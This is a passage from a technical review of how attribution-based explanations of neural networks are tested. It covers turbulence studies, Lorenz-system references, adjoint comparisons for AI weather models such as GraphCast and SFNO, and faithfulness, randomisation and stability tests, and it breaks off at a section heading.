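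Where the flow had hardly begun to slow, regions of slow fluid accounted for 56% of the total score. Near the point where the flow separates from the wing, they accounted for 16%, and the share from regions combining fast and slow fluid had risen from 20% to 67%. On average, the scores in these combined regions peaked at the boundary between the fast and slow parts. The team concludes that attribution "can discover organising structures".

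The pairs category contains every region that does not fit one of the simpler types. A larger region is more likely to include both fast and slow fluid, so the category may grow partly because the regions grow. The peak at the boundary may also come partly from the method, because the team selected regions for their high scores and averaged them around the midpoint between their fast and slow parts. Points near the middle of a selected region are more likely to lie inside it, and so to have high scores, than points further out. Repeating the analysis on artificial score maps with the same blob sizes but no link to the flow would show how large this effect is.

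The team argues that the scores cannot simply reflect the size of the fluctuations, because $u$ is zero at the boundary. This is a fair argument for $u$, but the other two components need not be zero there. The score for $u$ itself must also be zero at the boundary, because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference from the reference.

### Conditional surprisal

In *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (November 2026), Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues asked what distinguishes the high-scoring fluid. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the grid-point study, and it used that study's scores along with scores for a channel at a friction Reynolds number of 550.

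They compared the scores with conditional surprisal, which measures how unusual a change in velocity is given the starting velocity:

$$S = -\log f(Y \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the velocity along the channel at one point, and $Y$ is the velocity five viscous times later at the point where the flow would typically have carried the fluid. The function $f$ is the estimated probability density of $Y$ given $X$. If we treat $f$ as a simple probability, a change that happens half the time has a surprisal of 0.7, and one that happens once in a hundred times, 4.6. The calculation uses only the simulated velocities, not the network.

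High fluctuation energy was the main characteristic of high-scoring fluid. Even among points with similar surprisal, the method selected high-energy points far more often than low-energy ones, in many cases by orders of magnitude. We would expect this if the scores mostly divide up the energy of the next state.

Outside the classical structures, higher surprisal was associated with selection even among points with similar energy and distance from the wall. Between 5 and 12 viscous lengths from the wall, points with above-median surprisal were about 11 times as likely to be selected as the rest at the lower Reynolds number, and 5 times as likely at the higher one. Inside classical structures, the factor was only about 1.3.

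At the lower Reynolds number, this fluid fills only about 0.2% of the flow between 12 and 20 viscous lengths from the wall and accounts for less than 1% of the total score there. The size of the velocity change also explains much of the link with surprisal. Surprisal separated selected from unselected points with a score of 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.63 when the team compared only points with similar velocity changes.

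The reanalysis also weakens the case for the boundaries between fast and slow fluid. Highly surprising changes were about three times as common near the boundaries in high-scoring pairs as near other surfaces where $u$ is zero. But when the team matched the surfaces for energy and gave each equal weight, the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

Reverte-Badillo and colleagues state that SHAP describes contributions to a trained model's forecasting error, not a region's causal influence on the flow, and they call for controlled perturbations to test that influence. Their reading is much more cautious than the one in the control study, and I expect it to hold up better because it is limited to what the calculation measures.

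### Perturbing the flow itself

Osawa and Jiménez (2024), in *Causal features in turbulent channel flow*, had already run such experiments without a neural network. In a simulated channel with a friction Reynolds number of about 600, they replaced the velocities in a small cube of fluid with their average at each height. They then corrected the flow to keep it physically possible, restarted the simulation and measured how far it drifted from the original. Doing this about 256,000 times, with cubes of different sizes and positions, took 883 days of computing on a single graphics processor.

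Removing a structure to compute SHAP values is similar to these experiments, except that it shows the network's response instead of the equations' response. The network also forecasts only five viscous times ahead, whereas in two of the perturbation examples the difference between influential and uninfluential cubes was clearest after roughly 100 and 170 viscous times.

The answer depended on how Osawa and Jiménez measured influence. When they used the absolute size of the later disturbance, the best predictor was the size of the initial change. When they used relative growth, the most influential cubes were typically in sweeps and the least influential in ejections. In the first SHAP study, by contrast, ejections received 75% of the total score. The two results are compatible because the total SHAP score depends heavily on how much fluctuation the method removes, much as the absolute measure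 depends on the size of the initial change.

The perturbation study also provides evidence for a mechanism in which sweeps carry a disturbance towards the wall, where the shear (the change in speed with height) is strongest and amplifies it. If so, the difference between sweeps and ejections should disappear once we account for the shear each disturbance has met. When the researchers plotted growth against accumulated shear instead of time, the curves for influential and uninfluential cubes starting at the same height nearly coincided.

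These experiments are also limited because they used only one kind of perturbation, and earlier work suggests that the outcome depends on how the flow is disturbed. In addition, a disturbance can grow quickly without having much effect on drag.

The same approach could test the SHAP scores directly. Researchers could pair regions that have the same size, fluctuation energy and distance from the wall, one with high scores and one with low scores. They could then erase the fluctuations in each and follow the flow for a few hundred viscous times. If erasing the high-scoring regions changed the later flow more, the scores would contain causal information beyond energy. Measuring friction at the wall in the same runs would test the claim about drag. A thousand runs would take about four days on one graphics processor, at the six minutes per run that Osawa and Jiménez report.

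## Lorenz equations and weather models: explanations checked against known dynamics

The turbulence researchers could rerun a flow from altered starting states, but they couldn't independently calculate what score a region should get. For some systems, researchers can calculate the scores without a network and compare them with the scores from the explanation. They either build a target from known parts or derive the scores from the system's governing equations.

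### A target made of known parts

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, constructed a target. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies (departures from the usual value for the season), with 458 grid points each and the same correlations between places as in real monthly maps. They then gave each grid point its own function $C_i$ and added up the results:

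$$F = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each function has six straight pieces with different slopes. It is zero when the anomaly is zero, so the contribution of grid point $i$ relative to an average map is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. The team trained a network on 900,000 of the maps so that it would approximate $F$ very closely and any large error in the scores would come from the explanation method.

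The benchmark revealed systematic strengths and weaknesses of popular methods. According to Higgs and colleagues, it also showed that sensitivities and attributions are distinct quantities. In concrete model B, for example, the superplasticiser contributed +10 MPa to the predicted strength, but adding more lowered the prediction by 2 MPa per kilogram. Saliency would therefore give −2 and input times gradient −12, both with the wrong sign for a contribution.

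A sum of separate functions is an easy test for some methods, though. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both recover $C_i(x_i)$ exactly if the network has learned $F$ exactly. These two methods differ mainly in how they divide interactions, and the benchmark contains none. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the idea to convolutional networks that classify synthetic images. Whether correct attributions lead to new physics is a separate question, which Mamalakis, Chapman and Mayer (2025) take up in *Expanding the Limits of Explainable AI Tools in Generating Physical Insights*.

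### References from the Lorenz equations

Higgs and colleagues used a system in which the variables do interact. In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

Here $x$ describes the circulation, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences. With the usual values $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$, the system is chaotic, so small differences between starting states eventually become large. Plotted in three dimensions, the path of the state has two lobes that look like a butterfly's wings. The state circles in one lobe and then crosses to the other at irregular intervals.

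The team trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999 on test data.

To calculate how a small change in the starting state should affect the forecast, we linearise the equations around the actual trajectory:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\sigma & \sigma & 0\\ \rho - z & -1 & -x\\ y & x & -\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}.$$

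Meteorologists call this the tangent linear model. Chrust says in a lecture for weather forecasters, *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var Data Assimilation*, that running one takes about 1.5 times as much computation as running the full model. If we follow a small change in each of the three variables for 0.25 time units, we get a matrix $J$ of nine sensitivities, where $J_{oi}$ is the effect of input $i$ on output $o$.

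Higgs and colleagues then inserted these physical sensitivities into the formulas of the explanation methods, in place of the network's gradients:

| Explanation methods | Physical reference for input $i$ and output $o$ |
|---|---|
| Saliency | $J_{oi}$ |
| Input times gradient, LRP | $x_i\,J_{oi}$ |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the average of $J_{oi}$ on the line from $x'$ to $x$ |

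None of the references depends on the network. The tangent linear model is a standard tool, while the other two references are new constructions.

The references can differ a great deal even for a simple quantity. Take the rate at which $z$ changes, $xy - \beta z$, in the state $x=2$, $y=6$, $z=15$. The rate is −28. With the origin as the reference input, the three formulas give:

| | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Sum |
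|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 6 | 2 | −2.7 | not applicable |
| State times sensitivity | 12 | 12 | −40 | −16 |
| Averaged along the path from the origin | 6 | 6 | −40 | −28 |

A small change in $x$ has the largest effect on the rate, but $z$ contributes most to the rate's value. Both statements are correct, and the difference between them arises even without a neural network.

### Agreement within and between families

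The team compared seven explanation methods with the references at 500 states, which gives 4,500 scores per method. One measure was the correlation between the absolute values of the scores and those of the reference. When a method was compared with its own reference, this correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99, except for the LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions. When methods were compared with the reference of another family, it fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

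The same methods, applied to the same network, came close to the physics when the team compared them with the right physical quantity, so the low correlations don't mean that the methods failed or that the network was poor. Each family of methods measures something different. When the team calculated SHAP scores using nearby states as the reference instead of the average state, the pattern looked much more like saliency, because a comparison with nearby states roughly measures the effect of small changes.

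The high correlations are also easy to overrate. If a network's gradients are close to the physical sensitivities, putting both into the same formula will give similar results. A correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that the network has learned the right sensitivities, but it can't show that the formula gives the information a meteorologist needs.

Agreement on the sign of the scores was less informative, at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones, where guessing would give about 0.5. Higgs and colleagues attribute the fairly high mismatched values to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the same signs for all the references. That is only partly right, because multiplying a sensitivity by the state reverses its sign wherever the input is negative, as $x$ is throughout one lobe.

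### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate sensitivities

A correlation over all 500 states can be high even if the explanations are poor at some of them. Higgs and colleagues therefore also measured the error at each state as one minus the cosine similarity between the scores and the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same proportions and signs. They compared this error with the anisotropy of the physical sensitivities. The matrix $J$ turns a small ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, stretching it in some directions and squeezing it in others. Anisotropy is the largest stretching factor divided by the smallest, and it is high in the unstable region where trajectories cross between lobes.

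For six of the seven methods, the explanation error fell as anisotropy rose (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80). The network's forecast error rose with anisotropy (correlation 0.23). The team concludes that explanations can differ most from the physics where the forecasts are best. They suggest that errors grow slowly in the stable lobes, so a network can have many wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well.

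The cosine measure itself favours states with high anisotropy, however, and a short calculation shows how strongly. The Lorenz equations shrink volumes at a constant rate, so the three stretching factors always multiply to

$$e^{-(\sigma+1+\beta)\times 0.25} \approx 0.033.$$

If the middle factor is about 1, a higher anisotropy must come with a larger maximum factor, and so with larger sensitivities overall. We can then give a network the same mistake in a calm and an unstable state:

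| | Calm state | Unstable state |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching factors | 1.8, 1 and 0.018 | 5.7, 1 and 0.006 |
| Anisotropy | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cosine error if the sensitivities are off by a total of 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| Cosine error if the network reverses the middle direction | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The first mistake looks random, is at right angles to the true matrix, and has the same absolute size in both states. Its cosine error is over seven times as large in the calm state as in the other. In the last row, the network's sensitivity has the wrong sign along one direction, but this barely changes the cosine when another direction dominates. The trend that Higgs and colleagues found could therefore appear even if the network's sensitivities were equally inaccurate everywhere.

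This is closely related to the team's own explanation. The same absolute error in a sensitivity causes about the same forecast error for a nearby state, but the relative error is larger where the true sensitivity is small. That still matters when ranking the variables in a calm state, since a ranking depends on relative sizes. But the result doesn't establish that the network learned the dynamics better in the unstable region. Plotting the absolute difference between the network's gradients and $J$ would help to settle that.

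The link with forecast accuracy is also indirect, because the team correlates explanation error and forecast error with anisotropy but not with each other. The strongest correlation with anisotropy is −0.80 for explanation error, and the correlation for forecast error is 0.23. Given those two values, the correlation between the errors themselves could be anywhere from about −0.77 to +0.40. The safer conclusion is that an $R^2$ of 0.9999 did not guarantee accurate sensitivities at every state.

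### Four networks for the same convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for this conclusion in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated two-dimensional convection between a hot and a cold plate, the kind of flow that Lorenz simplified, on a grid of 128 by 64 points. They trained four networks with different designs on the same 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others.

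For a grid this size, following a separate change in every input would be slow. An adjoint model avoids this by working backwards. If $M$ is the matrix of the tangent linear model and $K$ is a single number calculated from the forecast, such as the average temperature in a small region, then

$$\nabla_{\text{start}} K = M^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\text{forecast}} K.$$

One backward run of an adjoint model gives the sensitivity of $K$ to every variable at every grid point. *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, a classic introduction for meteorologists, calls sensitivity analysis the main use of these models. Backpropagation performs the same calculation with the network's own Jacobian matrix, so a saliency map is the adjoint sensitivity of the learned model. Researchers can compare the map directly with the sensitivity computed by a physical model's adjoint, if one exists.

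Chen and colleagues calculated how the temperature of a small region depended on the flow up to 20 forecast steps earlier. The relative error in the table is the size of the difference from the adjoint divided by the size of the adjoint sensitivities:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
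| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But the sensitivity maps of three networks had relative errors above 1, which is the error of a map with zero sensitivity everywhere. The physical sensitivity formed a continuous band along the path of a rising or sinking current. The Swin Transformer's map showed patches of opposite sign instead, although its forecasts were nearly as accurate as the best network's over the same period.

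Even after the best possible rescaling, a map with a cosine similarity of 0.3 has a relative error of about 0.95, so rescaling would not make these maps accurate. The cosine measure's bias toward certain states is less of a concern here too, because all four networks were tested on the same flows.

Chen and colleagues also changed the starting states by finite amounts and reran both the networks and the simulation. Each network's gradients predicted its own response well, but that response differed from the simulation's. The saliency maps were therefore good evidence about how the networks behaved, but for three of the networks they were poor evidence about convection. A forecaster who used these networks to estimate how errors in the starting state spread would also get the wrong answer.

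The study doesn't establish which part of a network's design is responsible, because the designs also differ in size and in how smoothly their outputs vary. The team says that separating these effects would require controlled experiments. Training on forecast errors rewards correct values but constrains slopes only indirectly, so networks with similar values can easily have different slopes.

Chen and colleagues had no trusted adjoint for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so they examined an existing network's sensitivities over 11 El Niño events. The patterns were stable when the team left out one event at a time, and they correctly predicted the network's response to larger changes. Both checks concern the network, and the patterns' only link to the climate was that they matched known precursors, such as westerly winds over the Pacific. The team rightly calls this consistency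 rather than validation.

### Cyclone Xynthia

Weather forecasting allows a fuller comparison, because meteorologists have used adjoint models for decades and several learned models now forecast as well as physical ones. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two kinds of model for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They asked which features of the atmosphere most affected the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later.

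The physics-based sensitivities came from an earlier study that used the adjoint of COAMPS, a US Navy weather model. They were concentrated in a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, inside a much larger band of moisture stretching from the Azores towards Portugal. Gradients from SFNO, a neural network trained on past weather, highlighted an elongated structure in the same place. Both models also produced an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind. SFNO's sensitivities were smoother and had lower peaks than those from COAMPS.

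The team then added gradient-based disturbances to the starting state. More moisture in the sensitive area strengthened the storm in SFNO's forecast, and the opposite change weakened it by a similar amount. The physical model had responded in much the same way.

The agreement in pattern is striking because SFNO's training included no information about how the weather would have responded to a different starting state. For the same reason, memorising Xynthia, which was in the training data, would not have been enough to get the sensitivities right. Still, the team calls the comparison "purely qualitative". The models started from different data, used different grids and did not share all their variables, so nobody knows how much two good models should disagree. SFNO also had a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which the team knows of no physical reason.

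In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, Doyle and Lloveras (2026) make a larger comparison and report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physical adjoints in over 100 cases. Doyle also worked on the Xynthia study. A correlation of 0.7 means that one map accounts for about half the variation in the other. That is far better than chance and suggests that Xynthia was not a lucky case, but the maps could still differ substantially in detail.

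### GraphCast after six hours

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) report a less favourable result in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, which led to a journal article in 2026. They compared the sensitivities of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph network for global forecasts, with those of MPAS-A, a conventional weather model. They first confirmed that their gradients for GraphCast were numerically correct. Two quantities that must be equal for a correct adjoint agreed to 15 digits.

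In one test, the team changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. Both models showed a response downstream, but GraphCast also showed a strong response at the original point, which MPAS-A did not. Air in a jet of 50 metres per second travels about 1,100 km in six hours, so most of the disturbance should have moved on. This artefact may occur because GraphCast calculates a forecast by adding a predicted change to the current state, so a disturbance stays where it is unless the network has learned to remove it.

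The team then worked backwards to find what had affected the temperature at that point. In MPAS-A, it depended on temperatures upstream six hours earlier, whereas in GraphCast it depended only on the earlier temperature at the same point. GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times as large as MPAS-A's, and the strongest were mostly above the jet.

The error in the temperature pattern is hard to explain by the limits of the MPAS-A adjoint, because the adjoint describes how air and waves carry a disturbance downstream. The moisture result is less clear. The adjoint leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, whereas GraphCast's gradients include whatever it has learned about them. Condensing water releases heat, so an adjoint that included these processes might show a stronger effect of moisture. In the Xynthia study, the physical model included clouds and rain, and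 the moisture patterns matched. But that study used a different network, so it doesn't show that GraphCast is right.

The choice of unit may also make the moisture error look more important than it is. Air above the jet stream contains very little water, so a change of one gram per kilogram there would be enormous. Multiplying each sensitivity by the normal variation in humidity at that height would show whether the error could affect a realistic forecast.

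NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations of motion with neural networks for processes such as clouds, did better in the same comparison. Its sensitivities spread upstream as expected but contained noise at various heights, especially for temperature. Tian and colleagues suspect the noise comes from the learned components.

Doyle and Lloveras, by contrast, call GraphCast's gradients dynamically consistent and valid for ten days or more. The difference may be partly because they calculated the sensitivity of the total forecast error over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic after five days, and averaging over such a large area can smooth out artefacts at single points. Their evidence for longer forecasts is also weaker. Physical adjoints become unreliable after a few days, when disturbances are too large for a linear approximation, so they had to judge the sensitivity patterns by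 what they know about how storms grow.

Improving a forecast with a model's gradients doesn't show that the gradients are physically correct either. Vonich and Hakim, in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), used GraphCast's gradients to adjust its starting states and reduced its ten-day errors by 86%. The forecast would improve whether the adjustments corrected errors in the recorded weather or compensated for errors in GraphCast. Starting a different weather model from the adjusted states helps to distinguish the two, because adjustments that compensate for GraphCast's errors should do little to improve another model's forecasts.

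### Disturbances that should grow

Learned models may also react too weakly to small disturbances. Penny argued at a workshop in April 2026 that this follows from training models such as GraphCast to minimise average errors. Suppose a detail that the model can't resolve determines whether a storm turns north or south. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the average of the two tracks, which changes little when the starting state shifts slightly. The gradients then don't reveal the disturbances that would grow fastest. Such damping would fit the smooth, low peaks in SFNO's map of Xynthia, although the model's limited resolution could produce them too. The damping would not be a problem in the Lorenz study, where the network received the complete state and only one outcome was possible.

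Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested how learned weather models respond to tiny changes. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances should grow quickly at first, which limits how far ahead forecasts can reach. None of the tested models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth and no sign of a limit, while others showed rapid growth only because of numerical noise.

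## General tests of an explanation, and what to report

Meteorologists can compare a network's gradients with the adjoint of a physical weather model. Nobody has an equivalent for the strength of concrete or the hardness of steel, so teams in those fields need tests that use only the network and its data. These tests can expose some wrong explanations, but passing any one of them doesn't show that an explanation is right.

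### Replacing features in order of score

The most common tests check whether changing the highest-ranked features changes the prediction. In a deletion test on an image classifier, the researcher blanks out pixels in order of score and records the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply after a few pixels are blanked out. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

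A regressor needs a different yardstick, because its prediction can go up and down along the way and neither end has to be near zero. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, switch features one at a time between a reference input $x'$ and the actual input $x$, starting with the highest signed score. They then add up how far the prediction lies above a straight line between the two ends:

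$$A = \sum_{j=0}^{d}\Big[f\big(x^{(j)}\big) - f(x') - \tfrac{j}{d}\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the input after $j$ of the $d$ features have switched. In a second run, they start with the lowest score and add up how far the prediction lies below the line.

In the two-ingredient concrete model, the straight line from the 40 MPa mix to the 44 MPa mix has its midpoint at 42 MPa. Cement has the higher score (+9, against −5 for water), so it switches first and takes the prediction to 50 MPa, which gives an area of 8 MPa. In the second run, water switches first and takes the prediction to 36 MPa, which gives 6 MPa. The total is 14 MPa. Random orders are a useful control because their expected total is zero, with or without interactions.

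Hama and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts house prices in Bangalore. In the first run, the average area, in units of ten million rupees, was 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, −0.02 for random orders and −0.09 for saliency, which did no better than random. Beating random is only a minimum requirement, however. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), a rank-based measure of faithfulness averaged 0.63 for SHAP on Californian housing data but only 0.29 on wine-quality data, compared with about 0 for random scores.

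A large area shows that the order is good for this particular comparison, but the test ignores the size of the scores. Gradient times difference gave +8 and −6, which add up to the wrong total, yet its area is the same 14 MPa. Scores of +900 and −5 would also give 14 MPa. Another ranking can give a larger area than the correct Shapley ranking. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 1 MPa on their own, and an interaction between the first two takes away 1.5 MPa. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1 MPa, but switching the third feature before the second gives a larger area.

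For regression, *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for tabular data, instead ranks features by absolute score and measures the absolute change in the prediction, because a large negative contribution matters as much as a large positive one. This is reasonable for finding which features matter most, but it can't detect a wrong direction, so scores of −9 for cement and +5 for water would pass even if both signs were wrong.

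### Measures that disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the actual change in the prediction and the change implied by the scores, over a chosen set of perturbations.

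Even infidelity alone can rank either of two explanations higher, depending on the perturbations. In concrete model B, removing all 6 kg of superplasticiser lowers the predicted strength by 10 MPa, and adding another kilogram also lowers it, by 2 MPa. The SHAP score of +10 MPa correctly gives the effect of removing all 6 kg, but treating it as a slope (10 MPa divided by 6 kg) wrongly implies that another kilogram would add about 1.7 MPa. The gradient of −2 MPa per kilogram correctly gives the effect of adding a kilogram, but wrongly implies that removing all 6 kg would raise the predicted strength by 12 MPa.

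The same kind of disagreement appears in practice. When Sithakoul and colleagues explained a network that predicts diamond prices, saliency had the best infidelity and stability of six methods, but by far the lowest correlation between its scores and the effects of removing features (0.30, compared with 0.88 for SHAP).

Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. An engineer who plans to adjust a dosage slightly should test small changes, and one who wants to know what an additive contributes should test removing it. They leave most regression problems aside, because someone would first have to specify which changes in the output support an explanation.

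Researchers can also design an explanation method to score well on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network to produce image importance maps that maximise the insertion score. The maps also did well on other measures, so this may be a good way to explain a model. But a high insertion score is weak evidence for a method trained to maximise it.

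### Impossible inputs

Replacing features one at a time can create inputs that could never occur, such as the overfilled cubic metre of concrete. Hama and colleagues met this problem with CERN data on electron collisions. Their network used 16 features to predict the invariant mass of two electrons, which depends on the electrons' energies and momenta. Eight of the features are independent and determine the other eight. If one replaces an electron's momentum but not its energy, the new input describes an electron that can't exist.

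When the team paired collisions at random, one pair produced an area of over 150 GeV, compared with an average of about 30 GeV. The network had responded extremely strongly to an artificial input between the two collisions. SHAP and integrated gradients both identified the features responsible, so they scored very highly for describing how the network behaves on inputs that no real collision could produce.

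The results also depend on the reference input. The table shows the average area in the first run, in GeV, for two kinds of reference:

| Method | A similar real collision | The average of every feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| Input times gradient | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Random order | −0.4 | 4.2 |

Input times gradient does badly in one column and about as well as integrated gradients in the other. This is likely because the team standardised the features, so multiplying by the input in effect compares each feature with its average. The test therefore partly measures whether a method uses the same reference as the test. SHAP also has a built-in advantage because, like the test, it replaces features with reference values.

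The similar collision is the better reference. For each input, the team chose from the nearest collisions that differed in every feature, taking the one whose prediction differed most. This keeps the artificial inputs closer to real ones, but they can still be impossible. For a mixture, a team can do better by switching ingredients in groups that preserve the total volume.

Another option is to remove the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and train a new model. The advantage is that the new model learns from data without those features. But when Hama and colleagues tried this, the error rose almost linearly as they removed more features, so the top-ranked features seemed to matter no more than the others. The remaining features may have compensated for those removed. Another limitation is that retraining tests how well a new model can do without a feature, not how the original model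 uses it.

### Randomising the weights or the measurements

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simpler test. The researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and recomputes the scores. If the scores barely change, they can't be describing what the network learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, saliency and integrated gradients pass, while guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for images, fails. Their table of published results has no entry for LIME or for the general and tree-based versions of SHAP, the methods that materials scientists use most.

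Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the weights. For the linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient gives the correct explanation, $(w_1, w_2)$. An explanation that swaps the scores to give $(w_2, w_1)$ changes just as much when the weights change, so it also passes.

A sound method can also seem to fail. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that this can happen for reasons other than ignoring the weights. One reason in regression is that, in integrated gradients, a feature's distance from the reference stays the same when the weights change. If a concrete mix has an unusual amount of cement and is otherwise close to the reference, cement will probably rank first under random weights as well. With few features, rankings can also match by chance. Four features have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings agree completely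 about 4% of the time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) recommends several random runs for this reason.

In a related test, the researcher shuffles the measured strengths among the rows, trains a new model and recomputes the scores, which should change. This also works for tree ensembles, which have no network weights. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) requires the model in its image classification tests to fit more than 95% of the shuffled training labels, although the model can then only guess on new images. A regression test needs a similar condition. Otherwise the new model may predict the average strength for every mix, which pushes all scores towards zero and makes almost any method appear to pass.

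If the scores do change, they depend on how the features relate to the measurements in the training data, but the change doesn't show that the features' physical content matters. The random-descriptor control from the chemistry dispute tests that more directly.

### Stability near a threshold

Stability tests compare the scores for an input with those for slightly different inputs. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) measures the average distance between the two sets of scores, using random neighbours drawn from a distribution meant to resemble the training data. A small distance is reassuring for an engineer whose sensor readings fluctuate. But a method that gives the same wrong explanation for every input is also perfectly stable, as *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out.

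Stability is also the wrong thing to require where the output really does jump. A 2 MW wind turbine, for example, produces full power at a wind speed of 24.9 m/s but shuts down and produces nothing at 25.1 m/s. With calm air as the baseline, the correct score for wind speed is +2,000 kW at 24.9 m/s and 0 at 25.1 m/s. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that sends inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, where it may use entirely different features.

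The scores from a complete method add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the prediction jumps by $J$ between two neighbouring inputs and the reference $x'$ stays the same, the sum of the scores also jumps by $J$. With $d$ features, at least one score must therefore change by $J/d$ or more, however close together the inputs are. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a more general version for any explanation that responds to large changes in the model's output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that explanations forced to change slowly everywhere will miss small changes in the input that alter the prediction.

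A better test considers only neighbours with almost the same prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reports a definition of stability along these lines. This test still catches a weakness of gradient-based scores. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so a small step across an edge can change the gradient abruptly while the prediction hardly changes. Near a real threshold, the team should report the scores on each side separately.

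### What a complete report contains

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. No standards body has adopted it. The table applies the checklist to an invented example in which a team compares a concrete specimen with a reference specimen. In the first specimen, 20 kg of water has replaced 53 kg of the reference's aggregate, and 92 kg of slag has replaced 100 kg of its cement. The first specimen is also 90 days old, while the reference is 28 days old.

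| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Ten ReLU networks that predict strength in MPa (not its logarithm), with a typical error of 6 MPa on recipes absent from training |
| 2. Features and grouping | Three features: water for aggregate, slag for cement, and age; signed scores in MPa |
| 3. Reference input | The 28-day reference mix, with a predicted strength of 40 MPa |
| 4. Meaning of a missing feature | It keeps its reference value; both replacements preserve the total volume |
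| 5. Path or sampling | Shapley values over all six orders |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Complete: −4 (water), −3 (slag) and +10 (age) add up to the predicted difference of +3 |
| 7. Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Exact for each network; standard deviations over ten seeds of 1, 2 and 2 MPa |
| 8. Randomisation checks | Networks fitted closely to shuffled strengths gave no consistent ranking |
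| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Insertion and deletion areas total 28 MPa (random order: 0); scores move by less than 0.5 MPa when the replacements change by 1% |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Slag lowers the predicted strength by 5 MPa at 28 days but only 1 MPa at 90 days, and its score averages the two |

Grouping the ingredients accounts for their strongest dependence, because every combination in the calculation fills exactly one cubic metre. Using different seeds shows the variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from having a limited dataset. To include that uncertainty, the team would have to retrain on resampled recipes.

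The checklist has no item for the conclusion, so a team should also report which of the three claims it is making. The example supports a claim about the model, that these networks predict a lower strength when water replaces aggregate in this mix. The other two claims would need measurements on real concrete.

A filled-in checklist can also leave important questions open. One of the paper's own examples describes a tree ensemble for credit risk that passes a randomisation check "under random weights", without explaining what that means for trees. It also gives an infidelity of 0.012 with nothing to compare it with. In a strength model, infidelity has the unit MPa², and its size depends on how much the predictions vary. A useful comparison is the infidelity of all-zero scores, which equals the average squared change in the prediction.

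### What laws and standards require

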